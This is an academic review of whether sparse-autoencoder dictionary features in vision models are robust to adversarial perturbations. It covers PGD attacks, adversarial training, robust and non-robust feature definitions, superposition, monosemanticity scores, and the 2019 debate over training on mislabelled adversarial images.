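# Robust and brittle features in the sparse dictionaries of vision models

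## What makes a dictionary feature robust, predictive or meaningful

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and computes something from it, such as a class label ("airplane", "frog") or a vector that another program can compare with text. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a single entry, or neuron, may be large for photographs of both cellphones and rulers. Dictionary learning methods rewrite the list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each dictionary entry will stand for one thing. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The results often look good because people who view the images that activate a dictionary entry most strongly tend to see a shared subject, such as parrots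 or Brazilian landmarks.

Research on adversarial examples showed that vision models rely both on patterns that people recognize and on patterns that no person would. The unrecognizable patterns help a model guess the right label on ordinary images, but someone who knows the model can reverse them with a change to the image too small to see. A dictionary learned from a model's activations could contain either kind of pattern, or mixtures of the two.

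The word "feature" has more than one meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, a property of the input that people can understand, and a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. It tentatively favours the third. Work on adversarial examples uses the first meaning, while people who browse a dictionary of features usually hope to find features in the second sense.

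### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it correctly. Researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ measure applies this limit to the change in each color value of each pixel, while the $\ell_2$ measure applies it to the length of the whole change, treated as one vector. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each color value by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files.

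Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update rule as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the model's error (its loss) on an image with true label $y$, and $\theta$ is its weights. The attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, then moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back into the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$, which for an $\ell_\infty$ budget means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The attack repeats this tens of times, usually from a random starting point inside the budget. The older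 fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

A failed PGD attack is weak evidence of safety because PGD is a search, and a better search might have succeeded. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that this is less of a problem than it sounds. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for judging defenses.

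The same paper by Mądry and colleagues turned the attack into a way of training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* error small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In practice, PGD perturbs each training image, and the model learns from the perturbed image with its correct label. Under the strongest attacks, the resulting networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

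### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains on the activations of a larger, finished one. Let $v$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, write out for vision transformers, the encoder computes

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(v - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \operatorname{ReLU}(h),$$

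and the decoder rebuilds the input from the result:

$$\hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector $a$ has $n$ entries, usually many more than $d$. One dictionary feature consists of one entry $a_j$, its activation, together with the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its direction in activation space. Training minimizes

$$\lVert v - \hat v\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_1.$$

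The first term rewards a faithful reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The quantity of interest is L0, the number of features active on an input, but L0 changes in whole-number steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Stevens and colleagues therefore train with the $\ell_1$ penalty and use L0 to choose among the trained autoencoders.

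TopK autoencoders don't use the penalty. They keep the $K$ largest entries of $h$ and set the rest to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly. Under attack, a small change in $v$ can make a feature ranked just inside the top $K$ drop to zero because a *different* feature now has a larger entry. This doesn't happen with ReLU, where a small change in $v$ always produces a small change in $a$.

The number of active features varies widely. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for CLIP, an image encoder trained to match images with their captions. These autoencoders expand 768 activations into 49,152 features. About 500 or more features are active on each image patch, compared with the 12 to 74 per token that the paper cites for a small language model. When TopK limited the number to 64 or 128, some features still responded to unrelated things.

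A dictionary also leaves some of the variance in the activations unexplained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues found that a CLIP autoencoder explained 31.3% of this variance with $K=1$, 66.8% with $K=20$ and 74.9% with $K=50$. An attack can act through the unexplained remainder, where it would not show up in any dictionary feature.

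The reason for wanting more features than neurons is the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues suppose that a layer represents each feature by a direction, and that its activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value: $v = \sum_i z_i d_i$. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so. A network whose features are rarely active can exploit this and store more features than it has dimensions, which is what superposition means. The price shows up when something reads a feature off with a dot product. For directions of length 1,

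$$d_i \cdot v \;=\; z_i \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the true value. The sum is interference, a false signal from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $d_i$. In one of their small networks, five features share two dimensions and point to the corners of a pentagon. When one feature has value 1 and the other four are zero, its two neighbors still read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31s, though it also reduces the true signal. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the directions and values from $v$ alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treat interference as a cause of adversarial examples and test this mainly on toy networks.

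### Usefulness and robust usefulness

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions of robust and non-robust features, for a task with two classes labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Both the furriness of an image and the value of one pixel would be features.

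A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives when an attacker shifts every image in the worst allowed way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. The attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. Ordinary training rewards whatever predicts the label, so it does not discourage such features. In later experiments with mislabeled images, the same paper showed that ordinary datasets contain many of them.

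The definition is lenient because it depends only on the sign of the correlation. A feature whose correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.05 under attack still counts as robust.

To apply these definitions to a dictionary, take feature $j$ and one class $c$. Draw half the images from class $c$ and half from the other classes; otherwise, with a thousand classes, the images outside $c$ would swamp the average. Let $a_j(x)$ be the feature's activation on image $x$, computed by running the image through the vision model and then through the encoder. Let $f_j(x)$ be that activation after subtracting its mean on clean images and dividing by its standard deviation there. The usefulness of feature $j$ for class $c$ is then half the gap between two averages:

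$$\rho_{j,c} = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[f_j(x)\mid c\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f_j(x)\mid \text{not } c\right]\Big).$$

Under attack the gap closes from both sides, because the attacker suppresses the feature on images of the class and excites it on all others:

$$\gamma_{j,c}(\epsilon) = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} f_j(x+\delta)\mid c\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} f_j(x+\delta)\mid \text{not } c\big]\Big).$$

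A brittle dictionary feature has a solid $\rho_{j,c}$ and a negative $\gamma_{j,c}$.

Two practical points follow. The attacker in this formula aims at the feature, whereas the usual PGD attack aims at the model's final answer. A feature that sits still while PGD fools the classifier may simply have been irrelevant to that attack, and it could give way at once to an attacker who went for it. To measure $\gamma_{j,c}$, an experimenter has to run PGD with the feature itself as the target. The second point is that PGD may miss the true minimum or maximum. It can prove a feature brittle but can't prove one robust. (There is also a small trap: where ReLU has set a feature to zero, its gradient is zero too, so an attack that wants to switch the feature on should climb $h_j$ instead of $a_j$.)

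Ilyas and colleagues mention a gap in their definitions. Suppose we add a robust feature with usefulness 0.6 to an unrelated feature that has no usefulness but that an attacker can shift by 2, then rescale the sum to variance 1. The result has usefulness 0.42 and, if the attack leaves the robust feature unchanged, a worst-case value of about −0.99. It formally counts as a useful non-robust feature, although the part the attacker shifts predicts nothing. They argue that their experiments rule out this construction for the non-robust features they found in image data. That argument does not automatically extend to dictionary features. Interference adds a term of this kind to a feature's readout, so the feature could reliably track a real object and still be easy for an attacker to shift.

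### Three properties that come apart

Three claims about a dictionary feature are easily confused: that it predicts the label, that its activation is stable under attack, and that people recognize what it stands for. To be robustly useful, a feature must predict the label, and its activation must be stable enough under attack. Whether people recognize what it stands for is logically independent of whether it is robustly useful.

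Suppose a classifier has to tell photographs of frogs from photographs of airplanes. A faint pattern of static over the whole frame that is slightly more common in the frog photographs would be predictive but neither robust nor meaningful. The classifier would gain from using it, but no person would notice it, and an attacker could erase or insert it at will. The summed brightness of thirty pixels scattered at random would only be robust. An attacker limited to small changes could barely move it relative to its normal range, but it would be almost useless for telling frogs from airplanes, and nobody would have a name for it. A feature whose top activating images all show lamps could be only meaningful. People who saw just those images would readily call it the lamp feature, but it wouldn't help tell frogs from airplanes, and an attacker might be able to make it fire on any photograph.

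Stevens and colleagues describe a CLIP feature that responds to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. This is good evidence that people can recognize what the feature stands for, but it doesn't show whether the feature would stay inactive if someone altered a picture of Machu Picchu by 8/255 per pixel. The feature is also presumably useless for telling frogs from airplanes.

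### Why many small weights are easier to attack

An exact formula gives the effect of an attack on any feature that is a weighted sum of an image's color values. A 32 by 32 color image, for example, has 3,072 such values, each between 0 and 1. A diffuse feature might put a weight of size 0.01 on all of them, and a compact feature might put a weight of size 0.1 on just 30 and zero on the rest. Their weight vectors have nearly the same $\ell_2$ length, 0.554 and 0.548.

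An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget shifts a feature most by moving every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the contributions then have the same sign, so the largest shift is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the diffuse feature shifts by $0.0314 \times 30.72 \approx 0.96$ and the compact one by $0.0314 \times 3 \approx 0.09$.

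Random noise would not show this difference. If we tossed a coin for each value to decide whether to add or subtract 8/255, both features would typically shift by about 0.017. An $\ell_2$ budget doesn't separate them either, because the worst shift is then $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ length, which is almost the same for both. The diffuse feature's weakness is specific to an attacker who can change every pixel a little and knows all the signs.

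Under the definitions above, a linear feature with variance 1 has a worst-case correlation of exactly $\rho - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values. If both features have variance 1 and usefulness 0.5, the diffuse one has a worst-case correlation of −0.46 and is non-robust, while the compact one has 0.41 and is robust.

This result depends on the assumption of equal variance, because a feature's robustness depends on the size of the worst shift relative to the clean signal. If all 3,072 weights are positive, the diffuse feature is just overall brightness, which can range from 0 to 30.72. A shift of 0.96 is about 3% of that range, the same fraction as for the compact feature, so brightness is hard to attack even though it is diffuse. The diffuse features that are easy to attack have weights of mixed sign. Neighboring pixels in natural images resemble each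 other, so the contributions to these features mostly cancel and the clean signal is small.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, built a defense on this mechanism. They compressed images with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most and generally gives every pixel some weight in each. They compared it with sparse PCA, which forces most of the weights to zero. If $W$ is the compression matrix, a linear classifier with weights $u$ on top of it keeps its answer under every $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than

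$$\epsilon^\star_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert W^\top u\rVert_1},$$

where the margin $m(x)$ measures how far the clean image lies on the correct side of the decision threshold. The denominator is the sum of absolute weights again, now for the whole path from pixels to answer.

The experiments used a small nonlinear network on top of 100 to 200 components from either ordinary or sparse PCA. The sparse components for MNIST kept about 5% of their weights, or 39 of 784 pixels. Both versions had nearly the same accuracy on clean images. Under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST, the ordinary PCA version dropped below 80% while the sparse one stayed above 95%. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the sparse version still had around 70% accuracy and the ordinary one was close to chance. PGD with 40 steps widened the gap. A second task, telling airplanes from frogs in grayscale images, showed the same pattern at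 lower accuracy. Sparsity also had a slight advantage under an attack that could only query the model's outputs.

These tasks and networks are small, and the exact guarantee covers only linear classifiers. It also depends on the margin, which sparse weights do not by themselves increase. The $\ell_\infty$ result fits the arithmetic well, but the $\ell_2$ side of the theory is weaker than the paper suggests. Steunou and colleagues also found an advantage for sparse PCA under $\ell_2$ attacks, which they attributed to sparsity shrinking $\lVert W^\top u\rVert_2$. But under their stated constraints, the components have length 1 in both methods. For ordinary PCA, whose components are orthogonal, $\lVert W^\top u\rVert_2$ then equals the length of $u$, and their bound for sparse PCA cannot be lower than that. The $\ell_2$ advantage probably comes from something else, such as larger margins.

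The sparsity of a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee robust features. It limits how many features are active on a given image, but each feature is computed from the activations of a deep layer, which may depend on every pixel. Setting L0 to 20 therefore places no limit on how many pixels can influence each of those 20 features. Sparse PCA instead limits how many pixels each component depends on, while typically most components are nonzero on any given image. For a small budget $\epsilon$, an attacker can shift feature $j$ of a sparse autoencoder by roughly $\epsilon\lVert\nabla_x a_j(x)\rVert_1$, the budget times the summed absolute gradient with respect to the pixels. Neither the $\ell_1$ penalty on activations nor the TopK rule controls that quantity.

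### How researchers measure meaning

People usually give a dictionary feature its concept label by looking at the images that activate it most and naming what they share. With tens of thousands of features this is slow, and Pach and colleagues devised a score to stand in for it. Their monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. For a feature $k$ and a large set of images, they rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and write $\tilde a^k_n$ for the result on image $n$. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, a model that learned from images without captions, supplies the similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair, as the cosine between their two vectors. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

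$$\mathrm{MS}^k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\,\tilde a^k_m}.$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a study of whether the score matches human judgment, run with 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each of 1,000 questions showed two grids of 16 images. The images came from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and each grid held those that most activated one neuron or dictionary feature. According to the preprint's appendix, participants answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority decided.

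The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100%, on 63 pairs, when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore separates very coherent features from incoherent ones well, but is poor at ranking features whose scores are close.

By this measure, autoencoders help. The neurons in CLIP's last layer score about 0.01, while the best feature of an autoencoder of the same width scores 0.82. But most features score much lower than the best. In the preprint's figures for an autoencoder four times as wide, the best feature scores 0.89 and the average is 0.23. A feature can also score close to 1 just by firing on only two nearly identical photographs. Scores also depend on the encoder used to measure similarity. With a CLIP model in place of DINOv2, the raw neurons score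 0.48 instead of 0.01.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether features were meaningful by intervening on them. They set chosen features to high values inside LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to process images and answers questions about them, and gave it unrelated writing tasks. The feature's concept appeared in 48.7% of the answers. This suggests that an attacker who could activate such a feature by altering an image's pixels would sometimes change the larger model's output.

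This evidence comes only from clean photographs, which supply both the activations used in the score and the pictures shown to annotators. Two features with the same activations on every image in the set therefore get the same score, the same grid of 16 pictures and the same concept label, even if an attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 leaves one activation unchanged and moves the other from zero to its maximum. Meaningful features may also be the robust ones, but testing this requires attacking the features in trained networks.

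Labels based on a feature's top images can mislead even without an attacker. Stevens and colleagues searched a DINOv2 dictionary for a counterpart to CLIP's Brazil feature. They found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

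## Training on mislabelled adversarial images

In 2019 many researchers regarded adversarial examples as by-products of imperfect training or high-dimensional geometry, unrelated to the task the network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by editing training sets. If a pattern too faint to see carries information about the label, a new network should be able to learn the task from that pattern alone. Sparse autoencoders for vision models came later, so a "feature" in this debate is usually a neuron, often one in a network's last hidden layer. The debate still matters for sparse dictionaries because it produced several competing accounts of what a brittle feature is.

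### Keeping only what a robust network uses

Ilyas and colleagues began with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, which they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Let $g(x)$ be the activations of this network's last hidden layer. For every training image $x$ with label $y$, the experimenters picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to solve

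$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2.$$

They gave the resulting image $x_r$ the label $y$. This works because the starting image is random, so anything the optimization leaves unchanged doesn't help predict the label. For example, if the starting image shows a truck, its wheels have no connection with $y$. Only the features that the robust network uses remain useful, at least approximately.

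They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure using $g$ from an ordinary network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, $\epsilon=0.25$ | Under attack, $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
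| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustly matched images kept 48.2% accuracy under an attack that left the usual network with 4.5%, even though nothing in ordinary training rewards robustness. The control rules out the matching procedure as the cause. The new network is still far less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the test photographs differ from the matched images it was trained on. On matched versions of the test images, its accuracy at $\epsilon=0.25$ was 62.5%.

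The control images mostly resemble the random starting pictures, so their labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on these images still classified 87.7% of clean photographs correctly.

### Labels that agree only with the perturbation

The better-known experiment isolates this effect. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target class for each training image. They ran 100 steps of PGD against an ordinary ResNet-50, perturbing the image within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 so that the network would classify it as the target, and then relabeled the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog might get an invisible perturbation and the label "frog".

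The researchers made two versions of the training set. In the random-label set, each image's target class was drawn at random. In the fixed-label set, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". They trained new networks on each set and tested them on clean photographs with the true labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, training on the random-label set gave 63.3% accuracy and training on the fixed-label set gave 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine kinds of animal, with a budget of 3, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

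The fixed-label result is the important one because it shows that the patterns PGD adds to images also occur in ordinary photographs, where they go with the correct class. A network can fit the fixed-label training set in two ways. It can learn to label images that look like dogs "frog", or it can learn to label images "frog" when they contain the faint pattern PGD adds when targeting that class. If the network relies on what is visible, it will label a clean photograph of a dog "frog". To label it "dog", the network must respond to a faint dog pattern that was already in the photograph.

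*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a world in which adversarial examples are only defects. In that world, the attacked network would give a large weight to some direction that means nothing in natural images. PGD could exploit that direction just as easily, and a new network could learn it from the perturbed images, but the new network would then do no better than chance on clean photographs.

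A further control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the network trained on the fixed-label set classified only 5.8% of clean photographs correctly. It gave the shifted answer ("frog" for a dog) 65.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% when an ordinary network had made the perturbations. When the perturbations contain no predictive pattern, the network learns to link the visible object to the shifted label.

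Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. The experiment also suggests that this happens because the networks learn the same brittle patterns. The team trained five architectures on the fixed-label set, and the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that set.

### Leaks, distillation and bugs

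The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. Some offered other explanations for the accuracy, and one showed that a different attack makes it vanish.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a small perturbation can also shift robust features slightly. In the random-label set, robust features start out uncorrelated with the assigned labels, so even a slight shift toward the target class creates a weak correlation that training can amplify. To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-label set. (The reply to Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that seems to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) The random-label result is therefore partly due to leakage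 from robust features. The fixed-label result is not, because the robust features there are strongly correlated with the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images that have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a network for only two epochs, then collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labeled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. Wallace concluded that training on mislabeled adversarial images is an indirect form of distillation, in which one network is trained on another's predictions.

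This is correct, but it is a weak objection. Engstrom and colleagues replied that one network passes features to the other, as they had claimed from the start. An undertrained network may label a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, and a new network trained on that label can learn that green suggests frogs. The two cases differ in which features are passed on. Green is a visible feature, but in the fixed-label set the visible features are all paired with the wrong labels, so the useful information has to come from the perturbation.

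Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made a stronger reply by constructing adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Let $f$ be the network under attack, $t$ the target class and $y$ the true one. Ordinary PGD lowers $L(f,x,t)$. Nakkiran also trained ten more networks $f_i$ on the same task, and lowered

$$L(f,x,t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right],$$

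which rewards a perturbation for fooling $f$ while the other ten still give the right answer. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, these attacks fooled $f$ 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of them transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment. With ordinary PGD, the new network got 33.2% of clean photographs right and gave the shifted answer for 27.3%. With the non-transferring attacks, it got 2.8% right and gave the shifted answer for 70.8%. If the remaining 29.2% of answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes, each would receive 3.2%, so a score of 2.8% suggests that the network had learned nothing that favors the true class. (The perturbations may not be empty, though. The second term in the formula also rewards strengthening whatever the ten other networks associate with the *original* class.)

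Nakkiran also used a toy problem to show where such bugs can come from. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple linear rule withstands $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.9, but changes of 0.01 were enough to alter the answer of a ResNet-18 on almost every test image when it had been trained until it memorized the wrong labels. A ResNet-18 trained for only one epoch was robust. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels already present in MNIST and CIFAR and argued that fitting them is one cause of vulnerability, though removing them did not make networks robust.

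Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would leave the predictive brittle patterns in place. That seems correct, and it means an attack can succeed without changing any useful feature. If the features in a dictionary barely change while PGD fools the classifier, the attack may have used a direction that predicts nothing.

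### Brittle parts of meaningful patterns

Even if brittle patterns carry information, they might not be separate from the patterns people see. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked at simple linear features for telling trucks from frogs and found none that was both clearly useful and brittle. Such a feature could be built either by adding up many brittle features, each nearly useless by itself, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one. The second method is the gap in the formal definition described earlier.

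Engstrom and colleagues replied that mixtures of that second sort cannot explain the fixed-label result. PGD could flip only the useless part of such a mixture, leaving the useful part paired with the wrong label. Training on that pairing would lower accuracy on clean photographs. So the 43.7% accuracy requires some features that are brittle and predictive in their own right. It doesn't measure how common they are, and mixtures could still outnumber them.

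To investigate what the predictive brittle features respond to, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish three types of pattern. Type A is one that people recognize, such as the shape of a dog, and robust features respond to it. Type B is a small but highly predictive piece of such a pattern, perhaps the texture of a dog's nose, which looks meaningless on its own and is easy to add to an image. Type C is an artifact of the dataset that happens to correlate with the label "dog" but has no link to the visible animal.

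Springer and colleagues combined the two constructions from 2019 to separate Type B from Type C. They trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images, in which only brittle features predicted the label. They then built test images by matching the activations of a robust network, so that only robust patterns in the images predicted the label. If brittle features respond only to Type C artifacts, the networks should do no better than chance, because the matching should have removed those artifacts. The networks should do better than chance if brittle features respond to pieces of real dogs, since some of those pieces should survive in the test images.

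On CIFAR-10, networks trained on random labels scored 21% to 23% on these images, where chance is 10%. Goh traced a similar score, 23.5%, to leaked robust features, so this result alone proves little. The fixed-label networks are the cleaner test, and they scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. On the nine-class ImageNet subset, where chance is 11.1%, the fixed-label networks scored 21.8% to 24.4%. The evidence for Type B is therefore decent on ImageNet but thin on CIFAR-10. It also depends on the test images being free of Type C patterns, which they may not be, because no adversarially trained network is perfectly robust. This is less of a concern for the ImageNet subset, where accuracy hardly fell when the matching network had trained against larger attacks.

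Springer and colleagues also found that targeted attacks transferred to ordinary networks of other architectures much better when they were made on a *slightly* robust network, trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of about 1/16, than when they were made on an ordinary one. This fits the idea that ordinary networks share the recognizable patterns and differ more in which small pieces they rely on.

### Dense mixtures

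Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give a mathematical account of how a learned feature could be mostly meaningful and still easy to attack. They suppose that an image is a sparse combination of dictionary elements plus noise,

$$x = \mathbf{M}z + \xi,$$

where the columns $\mathbf{M}_j$ of $\mathbf{M}$ are the elements and only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero. This is the same kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder looks for, except that here it lies in the images themselves. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, with weights $w^\star_j$ of similar size.

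For a two-layer ReLU network trained on such data, they prove that many neurons end up with weights of roughly the form

$$w \approx \underbrace{\mathbf{M}_j}_{\text{one element}} + \underbrace{\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^\star_{j'}\,\mathbf{M}_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}},$$

leaving out constants. Each neuron learns one real element of the images, plus a trace of all the others.

An example shows why the trace matters. Let $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 25$, let every $w^\star_j$ be 1, and let the 25 nonzero entries of $z$ be 0.2 or −0.2, so that the image has length 1. The label depends on the sum of these entries, which typically has a magnitude of about 1. A neuron tuned to one of the active elements receives an input of magnitude 0.2 from that element. The dense mixture contributes only about 0.0025, because just 25 of its 10,000 weights, each equal to 0.0025, multiply a nonzero entry, and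 the positive and negative entries mostly cancel.

A perturbation of length 0.2 can add 0.002 to every dictionary element in the image. The neuron's own element then contributes an extra 0.002, which is negligible, but the mixture contributes $10{,}000 \times 0.0025 \times 0.002 = 0.05$, or 20 times what it contributes on a clean image. All 25 active neurons shift by this amount in the same direction, for a total of 1.25, which is enough to overturn a typical clean sum of 1. With pure neurons, the total shift would have been 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as for the diffuse pixel weights discussed earlier, with dictionary elements in place of pixels.

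Training produces the mixture because each step of gradient descent moves a neuron's weights in a direction that agrees with the label on average over the data. The sum of all the elements, weighted by $w^\star$, is such a direction, so a little of it accumulates in every neuron. The mixture barely affects the output on clean images, so ordinary training doesn't push the weights to remove it, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training penalizes the mixture, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in their setting it makes the network robust while changing the weights only slightly, which they call feature purification.

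This account is compatible with the fixed-label result. The dense direction weakly predicts the label, because an image's component along it is the weighted sum that defines the label, obscured by noise. A network trained on images with this direction added could therefore do better than chance on clean images. Allen-Zhu and Li only conjecture this connection.

The theorems cover two-layer networks on artificial data. For real images, Allen-Zhu and Li trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how sparsely the learned features could rebuild 100 images. They used the lasso, which takes a fixed dictionary, here the trained network's features, and finds the coefficients that minimize a sparse autoencoder's loss. Features from ordinary training could rebuild the images sparsely, and features from adversarial training could do so more sparsely. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network,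 the rebuilt images used on average about 4% or less of the robust first-layer features.

They then rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the robust features. Perturbations that fool an ordinary network needed many features at once, while those that fool a robust network needed fewer and looked more like real images. The robust features could reproduce the ordinary network's perturbations almost exactly, so the problem was the number of features needed at once, not a missing direction. These results match the theory, but they are mostly curves for a few small networks, and clean and robust features differ only in degree when used to rebuild images.

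Deeper layers behaved similarly. In a ResNet-34, adversarial training after ordinary training barely changed the direction of most weight vectors in a chosen layer but raised accuracy under attack from 0% to more than 42%. Robust early layers did not protect later ones, as accuracy under attack was still 0% when the early layers kept fixed robust weights and the rest of the network was trained in the ordinary way.

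### Networks trained without labels

All these experiments used networks trained to predict labels. Many vision dictionaries come from other kinds of model, such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone, or CLIP, which learned from captioned images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the brittle features of a label-trained network are useful under other training objectives.

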